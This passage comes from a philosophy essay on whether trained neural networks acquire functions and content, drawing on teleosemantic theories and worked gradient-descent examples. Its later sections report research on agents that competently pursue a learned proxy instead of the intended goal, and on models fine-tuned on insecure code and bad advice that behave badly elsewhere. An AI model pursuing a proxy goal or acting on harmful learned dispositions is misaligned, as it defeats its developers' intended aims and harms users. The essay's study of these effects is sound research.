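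Kingsbury holds that something is a copy only if it shares some properties with the original, was partly caused by it, and would have lacked some of those properties if the original had lacked them. She accepts that learning by reward may meet these conditions. A pigeon in a box scratches, turns and occasionally pecks a button that delivers food, and over time the pecks multiply while the other behaviours decline. But she argues that people who learn from reading that Paris is the capital of France have usually not considered rival capitals and discarded the failures. She also argues that even when learning keeps some of an infant's early concepts and loses others, nothing seems to multiply.

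Synapses don't reproduce either, so her objection applies to the two-synapse rat. Garson and Papineau reject the reply that a successful synapse has offspring because it helps its neuron grow more synapses. A woman who has a second child because her first made her so happy has not produced a copy of the first. Garson and Papineau argue instead that copying is unnecessary, and that a trait can acquire a function just by persisting where others don't.

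They argue that the rocks lack functions mainly because selection takes place within a population, whose members affect one another's prospects. How fast one rock erodes doesn't affect the next rock, whereas synapses can compete. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and within a few weeks only one remains. They also suggest that selection typically builds on its earlier results. For example, a nerve fibre from a zebrafish's eye that wins a site in the brain can branch out and might compete again for new sites. But they don't require this, because peppered moths seem to have dark wings for camouflage even if selection produced only a single change of colour.

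So competition alone has to exclude the rocks. This condition is harder to meet than it appears, because the two-synapse example, as described, includes no competition. The rat finds food using S1 on one occasion and fails to find it using S2 on another. Unless the synapses also compete for something, such as space on the neuron they share, S1 would have survived just as well without S2, and the pair would be more like two rocks.

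### Functions that come from the learning mechanism

Some learning doesn't depend on reward. If a dog regularly hears a bell before its meals, neurons that respond to the bell become connected to neurons that respond to food because they are active together. The connection forms whether or not it helps the dog, so its usefulness doesn't explain why it is there. Garson and Papineau still want to count it as representing that food will follow the bell.

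They use Ruth Millikan's notion of a *derived function* for this. Natural selection gave the chameleon a mechanism that matches its skin to its background. When a chameleon sits on a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors met, its skin has the derived function of hiding it against that shade. Similarly, the conditioning mechanism evolved to form connections that match the regularities in an animal's surroundings, and the dog's new connection derives its function from that mechanism.

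Reward learning evolved too, so the rat's synapse could also have a derived function, which would make learning unnecessary as a separate source of functions. Garson and Papineau respond with the case of addiction. Nicotine and cocaine raise dopamine without providing the biological reward that dopamine normally accompanies, so the reward system strengthens drug-seeking. They find it natural to say that this behaviour has the function of obtaining the drug. The function can't derive from what the reward system evolved to do, so learning must have created it. This reading is reasonable, but one could instead call drug-seeking a malfunction with no function of its own.

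Derived functions can be very vague, which is a clearer reason to look beyond them. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) contrasts classical conditioning with how infants learn to recognise people. If infants have a mechanism that evolved to track individuals by their faces, what an infant learns about one face has the specific function of tracking that person. Conditioning can link almost anything, so its evolutionary function gives a new connection only the function of tracking something useful.

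Gradient descent is at least as general as conditioning, since engineers use it to train networks on photographs, board games and text. If a network's internal states got their functions only from the purpose of the procedure, they would all have the function of reducing error, which wouldn't distinguish a state that represents cows from one that represents grass. The purpose would also come from the engineers, but Dretske and his successors wanted to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions.

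### Outcomes that feedback stabilises

Shea assigns functions to what a whole system achieves. The system's internal states then get their content from relations to the world that help explain how the system achieves this. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two requirements. First, the system must produce the outcome *robustly*, meaning in response to a range of inputs and under a range of relevant conditions. Second, either someone designed the system to produce the outcome, or a history of past outcomes has *stabilised* that outcome. Stabilisation can happen through natural selection, through learning with feedback, or because the outcome helped an individual organism survive.

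Shea's account of learning doesn't require items that reproduce or compete. Suppose a volunteer learns to press F for one picture and J for another, and earns points that she can exchange for money. She now presses F for the first picture because doing so earned points before. Shea adds that this explains her behaviour even if we leave open why points or money influence her. One could treat a network's labels the same way, since they explain how training shaped the network's responses whether or not we also explain why people chose them.

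Feedback can favour an outcome that has not yet occurred, because a near miss can make success more likely next time. A rat swimming in a tank learns to reach a hidden platform partly because failing to reach it is unpleasant. Shea also describes people who try to touch a target while wearing goggles that shift everything they see 15 degrees to the left. They miss at first, then adjust over several attempts until they reach it. When they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction and adjust again. Each error seems to correct the next attempt, much as in gradient descent, so it isn't natural to describe this as a contest between reaching movements.

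Shea's definition drops competition but still excludes the leaking hose, because he lists the particular processes that stabilise functions instead of accepting every case in which a thing persists because of its effects. The hose neither learns nor belongs to an evolving lineage, and it isn't an organism. He argues that the list isn't arbitrary, because the processes on it tend to occur together with robust behaviour, and this combination makes it useful to explain a system in terms of representations.

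### Two weights and four trials

A very small network can stand in for Garson and Papineau's rat. It has one input for red and one for blue, each equal to 1 when its colour is present and 0 otherwise. Its single output $y$ is the strength of its tendency to eat:

$$y = w_{\text{red}}\,x_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{blue}}\,x_{\text{blue}}$$

Both weights start at 0.1. The target $t$ is 1 for a red thing, which is edible, and 0 for a blue thing, which isn't. After each trial, the training program changes each weight by

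$$\Delta w_i = 0.5\,(t - y)\,x_i$$

which is gradient descent on the error $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-y)^2$ with a step size of 0.5.

On the first red trial, the output is 0.1 and the target is 1, so the red weight rises by $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, to 0.55. The blue weight stays the same because its input is 0. On the first blue trial, the output is again 0.1 but the target is 0, so the blue weight falls by 0.05. A second pair of trials moves each weight half the remaining distance.

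| | Red weight | Blue weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After one red and one blue trial | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| After two of each | 0.775 | 0.025 |

After $n$ pairs of trials, the red weight is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.5^n$ and the blue weight is $0.1 \times 0.5^n$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Like the rat, the network comes to treat red things as food and almost to ignore blue ones, but it keeps both connections. It also receives a target whether or not it tries to eat, whereas a rat that refused every blue thing would get no feedback about them.

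Dretske's account fits this result well. The red connection grew because its input was active when the target was 1, so the input gained control of eating because of what it indicated. As with the sea slug, it doesn't matter that the connection already existed. The blue input indicates the absence of food just as reliably, but it has lost nearly all its influence on the output, so training has not recruited it for anything.

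Kingsbury's definition fits badly. The weights don't reproduce, though one might say that the tendency to eat red things does, like the pigeon's pecks. The update rule shows why this doesn't work. On a red trial,

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,w_{\text{old}} + 0.5\,t$$

so the new weight is halfway between the old weight and the target. If the red weight had started at zero, the network would have had no tendency to eat red things, but after one red trial its weight would still have been 0.5. Kingsbury's pigeon has to peck the button before food can reward the peck. The network can acquire a tendency that it never had before, and so the later tendency need not be a copy of an earlier one.

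Garson and Papineau could accept that the blue connection survives, because they allow for learning that strengthens some synapses over others. Their requirement of a competing population is harder to meet. If we delete the blue input, the red weight still goes from 0.1 to 0.55 and then to 0.775. Neither weight affects the other, so the red connection has no function by the test that excludes the rocks.

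A slight change to the training set would reverse this verdict. Suppose the network also meets edible things with red and blue stripes, which activate both inputs. If both weights are 0.1, the output is 0.2 and the blue weight gains 0.4. If the red weight is already 0.9 and the blue weight is still 0.1, the output is 1, so there is no error to correct and the blue weight gains nothing. The two weights now compete to reduce the same error, as weights in larger networks usually do. But the red connection grew because it led the network to eat edible things, with or without striped food in the training set, so it would be strange if it had a function only when striped food was included. The population requirement may be a good way to exclude rocks, but here whether it is met seems to depend on something that has little to do with content.

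On Shea's theory, feedback has stabilised the network's tendency to eat red things, but eating them is not yet a task function because the behaviour isn't robust. The network starts eating in response to only one kind of input, since Shea doesn't count slightly different shades of red as different inputs. A network that could also recognise food by smell, or in different surroundings, would come closer to having a task function. It seems sensible that the simpler network doesn't have one, since we gain little by describing a network with two weights in terms of what it represents.

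### Is gradient descent selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training gives language models the kind of history that teleosemantics requires. Arrangements of weights that reduce the error tend to survive, much as useful traits do in evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas each training update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and they call this the crucial disanalogy. They don't think it matters to teleosemantics, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between pursuing it normally and abnormally.

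Selection doesn't require variation to be random. Kingsbury's definition requires variation but not randomness, and Garson and Papineau's definition doesn't specify the source of the variation. A mutation that happened to be beneficial because of some chemical bias could still spread by selection.

A bigger difference is that the two-weight network has only one pair of weights at a time, and each update replaces it. The slope of the error shows how slightly different weights would perform, but the training program never builds those alternatives and lets them compete. One could instead train the same network by making twenty copies, changing each at random, keeping the best, and repeating. That would be selection even by Kingsbury's standard, and it should eventually reach much the same weights.

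If the red connection has a function after this second kind of training, it is hard to believe that it has none after gradient descent. In both cases it is strong because strengthening it made the network eat edible things. Under both methods, the effects of earlier changes to the connection explain its present strength, and this also makes it possible for a later response to be mistaken. Gradient descent is not selection in the strict sense, but that seems a better reason to base functions on learning with feedback, as Shea does, than to deny that trained networks have functions.

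Goldstein and Levinstein's reference to a goal is also too general to give one internal state a function of its own, because every weight in a network changes in the direction that reduces the same error. We have to know what that state contributed to reducing the error. Similarly, knowing that evolution favours reproduction doesn't tell us what a kidney is for.

### What has to exist before learning starts

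*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a different difficulty. Wu accepts that selection is a natural process that doesn't depend on anything having content. But teleosemantics applies only to states that later parts of the system already use in a suitable way. Wu argues that such a system is already organised to treat those states as guides to the world, and that we wanted to know how a system first becomes organised in this way. She finds a similar gap in Dretske's learning period. She argues that these theories explain *which* content a state has, and can't be extended to explain how anything comes to have content at all.

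The two-synapse rat does depend on a good deal of prior organisation. Before learning begins, its third neuron already causes feeding, and the rat already has a system that responds to food. But this doesn't seem to amount to treating anything as a representation. A neuron can make an animal chew without being about chewing, and we can describe that connection using only causes and effects. Wu could reply that even after learning, the rat's synapse still doesn't represent anything in her sense. She is interested in states whose content matters to how the system uses them, and whose errors count as errors for the system itself and not just for an observer. By that standard, Garson and Papineau's example may be too simple to show how representation begins.

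Deeper networks make the presupposition less plausible, because their states don't start out with an organised use. Take a chain in which an input $x$ activates a middle unit $h = ax$, which in turn produces the output $y = bh$. With the same error as before and a step size of $\eta$, the updates are

$$\Delta a = \eta\,(t-y)\,b\,x \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(t-y)\,a\,x$$

Training changes $a$, the middle unit's response to the input, by an amount that depends on $b$, the unit's current effect on the output. The change in $b$ depends in turn on the current value of $a$. Both can start as small random numbers, so the unit's sensitivity to the world and the network's use of it develop together.

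This also requires a change to Dretske's account of recruitment. The rat's state C indicated the light before training gave it a role in behaviour. The middle layers of a network may contain no such indicator before training, because the adjustments that connect a state to behaviour also determine what the state indicates.

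## Which of several correlated properties is represented

Dretske's rat learned to press a lever because a state in its brain, C, indicated that a light was on. But C also indicated many other things. In the setup that *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) describes, when the experimenter closes one switch, the light comes on and a second switch closes, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. So whenever C occurs, both switches are closed, the experimenter is in the lab, the city's power grid is working, and pressing the lever will produce food.

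On Dretske's theory, C represents whichever of these conditions it has the function of indicating. Stich thinks we can rule out the power grid, but he has no idea how to choose between the lamp, the chow and food in general. The record of rewards doesn't obviously help, because all the conditions held in every rewarded trial.

Even outside artificial experiments, it can be unclear which of several correlated properties a learned state represents. For example, a dog whose owner beats him and fumbles with the door lock when drunk might learn to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The state that sends him there might represent the sound, the owner's drunkenness, the owner's bad mood or the coming beating.

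### Why the description matters

Dretske had already discussed this difficulty in 1986, using the example of marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is a case of misrepresentation only if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they do so correctly, and the bacteria die because the field no longer leads to safety.

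When a network has learned about cows from pictures of cows on grass, one of its states might represent either cows or grass. Suppose that state becomes active in response to a photograph of an empty field. This is an error if the state represents cows, but if it represents grass, the state is correct and the mistake comes later, when the network infers "cow" from grass. An engineer who wants to use the state to detect cows needs to know which description is right.

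The problem can arise even when the candidate properties don't coincide perfectly. Stich borrows another example from Dretske, in which birds learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but taste fine. The internal state that makes a bird avoid a butterfly indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only a monarch or a viceroy where viceroys are common. If viceroys are common at one end of a region and gradually become rarer until there are none at the other, Stich sees no principled point at which the birds' internal state begins to indicate monarchs alone. When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, we can't say whether it has made a mistake.

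A training set removes some of this vagueness because it is finite, so we can count the viceroys in it. But even if we know that one photograph in 10,000 shows a viceroy, we still have to decide whether that is too many for the state to have indicated monarchs during training.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose engineers train a network on 1,000 photographs, half of which contain a cow. If grass appears in all 500 cow pictures and no others, a perfect grass detector and a perfect cow detector both score 100%, and no test on these photographs could tell them apart.

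Now suppose that 25 of the cows stand somewhere other than on grass, and that 25 pictures show grass without a cow.

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 475 | 25 |
| No cow | 25 | 475 |

The cow detector still scores 100%. The grass detector misses 25 cows and raises 25 false alarms, so it scores 95% on the 1,000 pictures. Only these 50 pictures favour the cow detector, because both detectors classify the other 950 correctly.

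The two-weight network that learned about red and blue food shows how training responds to this evidence. Suppose its inputs now signal cows and grass, with weights $w_c$ and $w_g$, and the target is 1 for cow pictures and 0 for the rest. If cows and grass always coincide in the training pictures, the two inputs are always equal there, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from zero, each weight ends at 0.5. The network then gives 1 for a cow on grass, but 0.5 for both a cow on a beach and an empty field.

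This even split depends on the two signals being equally strong. If grass gives an input of 2 instead of 1, perhaps because it fills more of the picture, each update changes the grass weight twice as much as the cow weight, and training ends with $w_c = 0.2$ and $w_g = 0.4$. The output for a cow on grass is still $0.2 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1$, but the cow on the beach now gets 0.2 and the empty field gets 0.8. If an output above 0.5 counts as "cow", the model is detecting grass. Any weights whose contributions add up to 1 would fit the photographs equally well, and the relative strength of the signals determined which weights training produced.

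The 50 exceptional pictures change this, though slowly. If the signals are equally strong and each update uses the average over all 1,000 pictures, the sum and the difference of the weights change as follows:

$$\Delta(w_c + w_g) = 0.975\,\eta\,[1 - (w_c + w_g)]$$

$$\Delta(w_c - w_g) = 0.025\,\eta\,[1 - (w_c - w_g)]$$

Both quantities approach 1, which means that the cow weight eventually reaches 1 and the grass weight returns to 0. But the sum approaches its limit 39 times as fast as the difference. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, the weights after 50 updates are about 0.56 for cows and 0.44 for grass. After 1,000 updates they are about 0.96 and 0.04. So even a complete list of the training pictures doesn't tell us what the network responds to, because that also depends on how long training went on. (A large network might instead memorise the 50 exceptions and go on using grass for everything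 else.)

We can easily test which property the finished network responds to by showing it a cow on a beach. But we need a theory of content to say whether its response to an empty field is an error. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which property the network represents.

### Several routes to one object

Dretske's 1986 proposal addressed whether a state represents a distant object or the nearby signs of it. Magnetotactic bacteria can detect oxygen-free sediment only by sensing the magnetic field, so a state that indicates the sediment always indicates the field as well. If they also had light sensors, we could still say that the state represents "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. There is then no fixed list of nearby signs for the state to represent, so it must represent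 the distant object that they all indicate.

The requirement that learning be open-ended might explain why a child's concept represents cows rather than patterns of light on her retina. She can learn to recognise a cow by its shape, then by its moo, then by its hoofprints. A network with frozen weights may not meet the requirement, because its ways of recognising something, though many, are fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still disagree about whether open-ended learning solves the problem of distance. It also notes that the requirement seems to exclude innate perception, and that Dretske appears to have dropped it in 1988 as a general condition on content.

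Even if the requirement solves that problem, it doesn't separate cows from grass. If every cow the child meets stands on grass, every new sign of a cow is also a new sign of grass, so adding more routes never favours one over the other.

The philosopher Dan Lloyd tried to explain what a state represents by the several routes that lead to it, without appealing to learning. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, illustrates this with Lloyd's imaginary device Squint, which moves towards light. Squint has two unreliable light sensors with overlapping fields of view, and it moves only when both fire. Two separate lights could trigger both sensors, but a single light in the overlap is a more likely cause. On Lloyd's theory, the state that moves Squint represents the single event that can trigger both sensors and is most probable given that state.

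When cows and grass always coincide, both have a probability of 1 given the network's state, and Lloyd accepts that a tie makes the representation ambiguous. With the 50 exceptions, if a state responds only to greenery, the probability of grass given that state is 1 and the probability of cows is 0.95, so on his account the state represents grass. Aizawa objects that Lloyd's conditions are too weak and assign the wrong contents. In this case they also imply that a state can rarely misrepresent, because it represents whatever it is the best sign of. This is much like the rule that failed for mice and shrews.

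### What the user needs and what the detector responds to

Much of the later debate concerns a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. These are usually flies, but the frog also snaps at pellets. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both derive the content of the state in the frog's visual system from natural selection, but reach different conclusions.

Millikan treats a representation as a message from a *producer*, here the visual system, to a *consumer*, here the mechanism that moves the tongue. The content is what had to be true for the consumer to do its job in the way that helped past frogs survive. Those frogs had to catch something nourishing, so the state represents frog food and is false when the pellet triggers it.

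Neander bases a state's content on what the mechanism that produces it was selected to respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On her theory, the state represents something small, dark and moving, so the pellet makes it true. The state can still be false in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

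Neander also has an answer to the problem of distance. The frog's visual system responds to a fly by responding to the light from it. Selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the fly, and not the other way round, so the content is the fly's visible features rather than the light.

Critics argue that on Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state must represent uninfected food with no crow nearby, because an infected fly, or a fly with a hungry crow beside it, does the frog no good. Millikan replies that the state could have such a specific content only if the visual system were sensitive to signs of infection and crows. That may be right, but it makes content depend partly on what the visual system can detect.

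Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan uses imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place with few snorf, although a living kimu may never have seen one. Pietroski points out that if we planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk right up to it. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory. She argues that the property a state represents can differ from the property that causes it, since otherwise no animal could perceive that something is nutritious.

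In the photograph case, the producer is the part of the network that forms the state, and the consumer is the later part that turns it into an answer. Suppose that cows and grass always appear together, and that training has produced a state that responds only to greenery. The people who labelled the pictures looked only for cows, so the consumer's answers were correct because cows were present. On a theory like Millikan's, the content would therefore be "cow". Neander's theory is about perception in animals, but on the same approach the content would be "grass", because the state responds to grass.

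So both theories give an answer even when cows and grass always appear together in training. On one theory the state represents grass, and on the other it represents cows. The "grass" reading lets us predict how the state will respond to a new photograph, while the "cow" reading lets us identify when the network has failed at the task it was trained for.

### The property that explains success

Fodor argued that if flies and small dark things always coincided in the frog's history, natural selection could not have favored catching one over the other. Shea replies that this is a mistake about causes, because two properties can belong to exactly the same objects even though only one of them explains what happened. Catching flies helped frogs survive because flies are nutritious, not because they are small and dark. Similarly, the cows in the photographs, not the grass, explain why the answer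 "cow" reduced the error.

In Shea's theory, a state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system achieves its task functions. The frog's state correlates with both flies and a pattern of light on its retina. But the pattern helps explain how the frog catches flies only because it correlates with flies, so the explanation in terms of flies is more direct.

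Shea allows a state to represent something that does not cause it. If a frog's state responded to patches of light on the ground where prey usually landed a moment later, he would still say that it represented the location of prey. A state that responds only to greenery could therefore represent cows. Shea judges contents by how well they explain behaviour and gives little weight to intuitions about simple systems, though some people will find this result hard to accept. In a network with a separate state for the animal's shape, the greenery state would probably have a different content, because he expects different steps in a computation to represent different things.

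Learning from varied cases can narrow a content further. Shea discusses a system in people and other animals that tracks roughly how many things are in a group. The number of objects often correlates with their total surface area. But if an animal has learned to choose the larger number across many kinds of object, only number explains its success in all cases. The 25 cows off grass in the photographs narrow the content in a similar way.

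He accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. His account leaves open whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object", and he thinks it should, since such a simple system has no use for the distinction. Daniel Dennett also regards this kind of indeterminacy as harmless, and Nicholas Agar combines the candidates, so that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving frog food. The corresponding content for the network would be "cow on grass", so the state would be in error if it occurred in response to an empty field or a cow on a beach.

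The photographs are an easy case for Shea because their labels depend only on whether a cow is present. If the engineers had rewarded the network only for pictures with both a cow and grass, or if two properties of the same object had contributed equally to success, neither would explain the success better than the other.

### Cells that learn to agree

Dan Ryder's SINBAD theory, from 2004, builds on an account of how a brain cell might learn without labels or rewards. The name stands for a set of interacting backpropagating dendrites, and dendrites are the branches through which a cell receives its inputs. Ryder proposes that each main branch receives different inputs and adjusts itself until its activity matches that of the other branches. Their activity can come to match only if something in the world makes their inputs correlate. The cell comes to track this common source, which is what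 it represents.

Suppose one branch receives information about an animal's shape and another about its coat. A cow's shape and coat occur together because both belong to the same kind of animal, so if the branches learn to agree, the cell represents cows rather than their shape or coat, although either can activate it. If a model cow activates the cell, the cell misrepresents it as a cow, because the model's shape has a different source.

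A third branch that receives information about the ground is a problem for Ryder's theory. If cows and grass always appear together, this branch agrees perfectly with the other two. If the pictures include the exceptions, it agrees with them in 95% of the pictures, which may still be enough for the cell to use it. Ryder can appeal to why these properties are correlated. Shape and coat go together because of what cows are, whereas cows and grass go together because cows graze, or because of where the photographer happened to stand. This seems a promising way to separate them, but the cell now tracks correlations with more than one source, and Ryder would have to specify which source counts.

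SINBAD also requires learning that rewards parts of a network for agreeing with each other. The cow network's labelled training only lowers the error in its answers, so a cow state could form from a single reliable sign. The theory fits better with methods that train a network to produce matching results for different views of the same scene.

### Agents that learned a proxy

Experiments with artificial agents have tested what happens when the intended goal coincides with another property, called a *proxy*, throughout training. The agents learn by reinforcement, in which the training program strengthens actions that lead to reward. When an agent remains competent in new surroundings but pursues the proxy instead of the intended goal, researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

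The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that Langosco and colleagues used in 2022. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, then tested it on levels where they had moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a similar result from mazes in which a piece of cheese was always in the upper-right corner during training. The agents later navigated skilfully to that corner and ignored cheese that was elsewhere.

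If content depends on success, the state guiding the agent represents where the coin is, because the reward in CoinRun came from the coin. The state is then false in the changed levels. If content depends on what the detector responds to, the state correctly represents the old location, and the agent has learned to go there. The second description fits the agent's behaviour somewhat better, because seeing the coin elsewhere does not correct it. But kimu would also walk towards a red flag among the snorf, and Millikan does not think that this settles what their state represents.

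A proxy can affect what agents learn even if it correlates with reward for only part of training. *Institutional AI* describes agents that earned reward by chopping down trees. While they were still clumsy, faster chopping always brought more reward, so they learned to chop as fast as possible. Once they became good at it, they cut down every tree. Their improvement had ended the correlation between speed and reward that shaped their early behaviour. They found a sustainable way of harvesting only after a long period without reward.

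An agent that does poorly in a new environment may have learned a proxy, or it may lack the skill to act there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts levels by whether the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, and scores agents by both, although the proxy score was never used in training. On levels where the two call for different behaviour, agents that did badly by the true goal still had enough skill to do well by the proxy. This supports describing their failures as competent pursuit of something other than the true goal.

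Neither check explains why an agent learns one property and not another. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small mazes where the goal was a coloured shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other move. During training, the goal's colour and shape always appeared together, so an agent could find the goal by either one.

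After training, Brown and Young put each agent into mazes with two objects, many of them combinations it had never met, and recorded which one it reached first. They ran each of 276 pairs of objects 100 times. The main comparison covered 108 agents, some trained on one goal and some on two in succession. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a single score, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

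Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature and black the weakest. This fits earlier findings about this type of network, and it resembles the two-weight calculation, in which a stronger signal gains more of the weight even though both signals predict the target equally well. When a second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent came to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. As with the striped food, the old feature leaves little error from which to learn the new one.

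These agents are a harder case for Shea's account than the cow network. The reward depended on reaching the goal object, and the object's redness and shape played no further part in producing the reward. Success therefore gives no reason to choose between "red" and "cross" as the content of a state that guides the agent, although it favours both over candidates such as the layout of the maze. Yet the agents' choices favour one of the two. We can predict that preference from facts about the network and its training, but predicting how an agent will respond does not establish when its response is mistaken.

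### Tracing a state back to its training examples

If a state's content depends on its training, it would help to know which examples produced it. *Influence functions* estimate how a single training example affected some measured property of a trained network. They belong to *training-data attribution*, a group of methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its data. In the version that Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from, the influence of an example $z$ on a measured quantity $f$ is

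$$I(z, f) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of the network's trained weights. $L(z,\theta)$ is the error on example $z$, and $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ lists how fast that error changes as each weight increases. $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the corresponding list for $f$, which might be the activation of one unit for one photograph. $H$, the *Hessian*, is the square table of how the average training error's slope in each weight changes as any weight changes, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The symbol $\top$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

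The formula answers a question about a slightly different training run. At the end of training the average error is at a minimum, so its slope is zero. If we now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the slope becomes $\epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta)$, and the weights have to move to bring it back to zero. The movement that does this is

$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Multiplying it by $\nabla f(\theta)$ gives the change in $f$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence.

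For the cow network with equally strong signals, we can work this out exactly. When cows and grass always coincide,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This table has no inverse, because the training error doesn't change when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, so the formula can't be used directly. In practice, researchers add a small number $\lambda$ along the diagonal so that an inverse exists. If $e$ is the remaining error on a picture of a cow on grass (the target minus the output), the picture's influence is $e/(1+\lambda)$ on both the cow weight and the grass weight. Every training picture therefore has the same influence on the response to cows as on the response to grass. Influence functions pick out examples, so they can't separate the two properties here, where every example that contains one contains the other.

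With the 50 exceptions, the off-diagonal entries of $H$ fall to 0.475, and the inverse exists. Giving a picture of a cow off grass extra weight in training changes the cow weight by about $20.5e$ and the grass weight by about $-19.5e$, per unit of extra weight. An ordinary picture of a cow on grass changes each by about $1.03e$. So if the remaining errors are similar, an exceptional picture has about 20 times the influence of an ordinary one on the cow weight. A researcher who ranked the pictures by this influence would find the exceptions at the top, and could then see what sets them apart.

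The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert, so researchers approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of an error surface with a simple shape, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that the estimates can be brittle when the shape is more complicated. That paper's system instead retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are most similar to those of a given output. This is faster, but a passage can resemble an output without having helped to produce it.

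One alternative is closer to what a historical theory of content needs. Barez and colleagues describe a method called TracIn, which uses saved checkpoints and needs no inverse. At each checkpoint it compares the direction in which a training example would push the weights with the direction that would reduce the error on a test example. It then adds up the results:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

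Here $z'$ is the test example, and $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ are the weights and the step size at checkpoint $t$. A positive score means that training on $z$ tended to reduce the error on $z'$. Unlike the formula with the Hessian, this one accounts for the path the weights took as well as where they ended, but it can miss what happened between checkpoints. Barez and colleagues also note that attributions in general vary between training runs because of factors such as the order of the data.

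Researchers have usually applied these methods to a model's outputs, but Kowal and colleagues apply them to its internal states. They choose a direction $v$ in a layer's activations, such as one found by a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and let $f$ be the activation along that direction. They can then estimate which training examples strengthened the state. They wanted to avoid selecting examples that merely share words with the test question, as the usual method often does.

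To test the idea, they fine-tuned two language models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction associated with "evil" behaviour, removed the highest-ranked ones, and trained the models again. Another language model then scored how evil the answers were. The removal substantially lowered the scores, and for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the new ranking method did best on all four datasets. Because the models were retrained without the selected examples, this is fairly strong evidence that those examples contributed to the behaviour.

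A faster version, which ranks examples by how active the direction is when the model reads them, was often nearly as good. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. But it doesn't estimate the effect of training. An example can activate a state strongly without having changed it, so a method that filters data well may still be wrong about how training formed the state.

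These results also cannot confirm the label "evil". The researchers chose the direction and its label before they looked for influential examples. If the harmful advice in the data was always also careless, the same examples would strengthen both a state for evil and a state for carelessness, and removing them would weaken both.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) works in the opposite direction, from influential examples to the properties they have in common. It separates a language model's training responses into those with positive and negative influence, then uses a sparse autoencoder to look for features that distinguish the two groups. Applied to the original cow photographs, where no cow stood off grass, this method would find both cows and grass among the shared properties and would give no basis for choosing between them.

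## What training on text can make a structure represent

The cow network learned from photographs, and light from actual cows had reached the camera. A language model in pre-training receives only text. At each point in a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training then lowers the error

$$L = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

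where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing but tokens appears in this formula. If the same text had described a different world, gradient descent would have produced the same weights from the same random start. It is therefore hard to see how a state inside the model could come to represent Paris, and not just the word "Paris".

This argument proves less than it seems to, because the cow network would also have ended up with the same weights if the cows in its photographs had been perfect cardboard models. On a historical theory, content depends on what actually produced the training data, so two identical networks can have different contents. But cows caused the cow pictures fairly directly, whereas many sentences about Paris come from people who were repeating other sentences, joking or writing novels.

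Take a feature that researchers have labelled "Paris is in France". It becomes active when the model processes a passage about where Paris is, and it makes "France" a more likely continuation than the name of any other country. During training, people wrote that Paris is in France, they believed it, and it was true. To see which of these the feature represents, we can imagine that after training only some of these three things remain the case, while the model stays the same.

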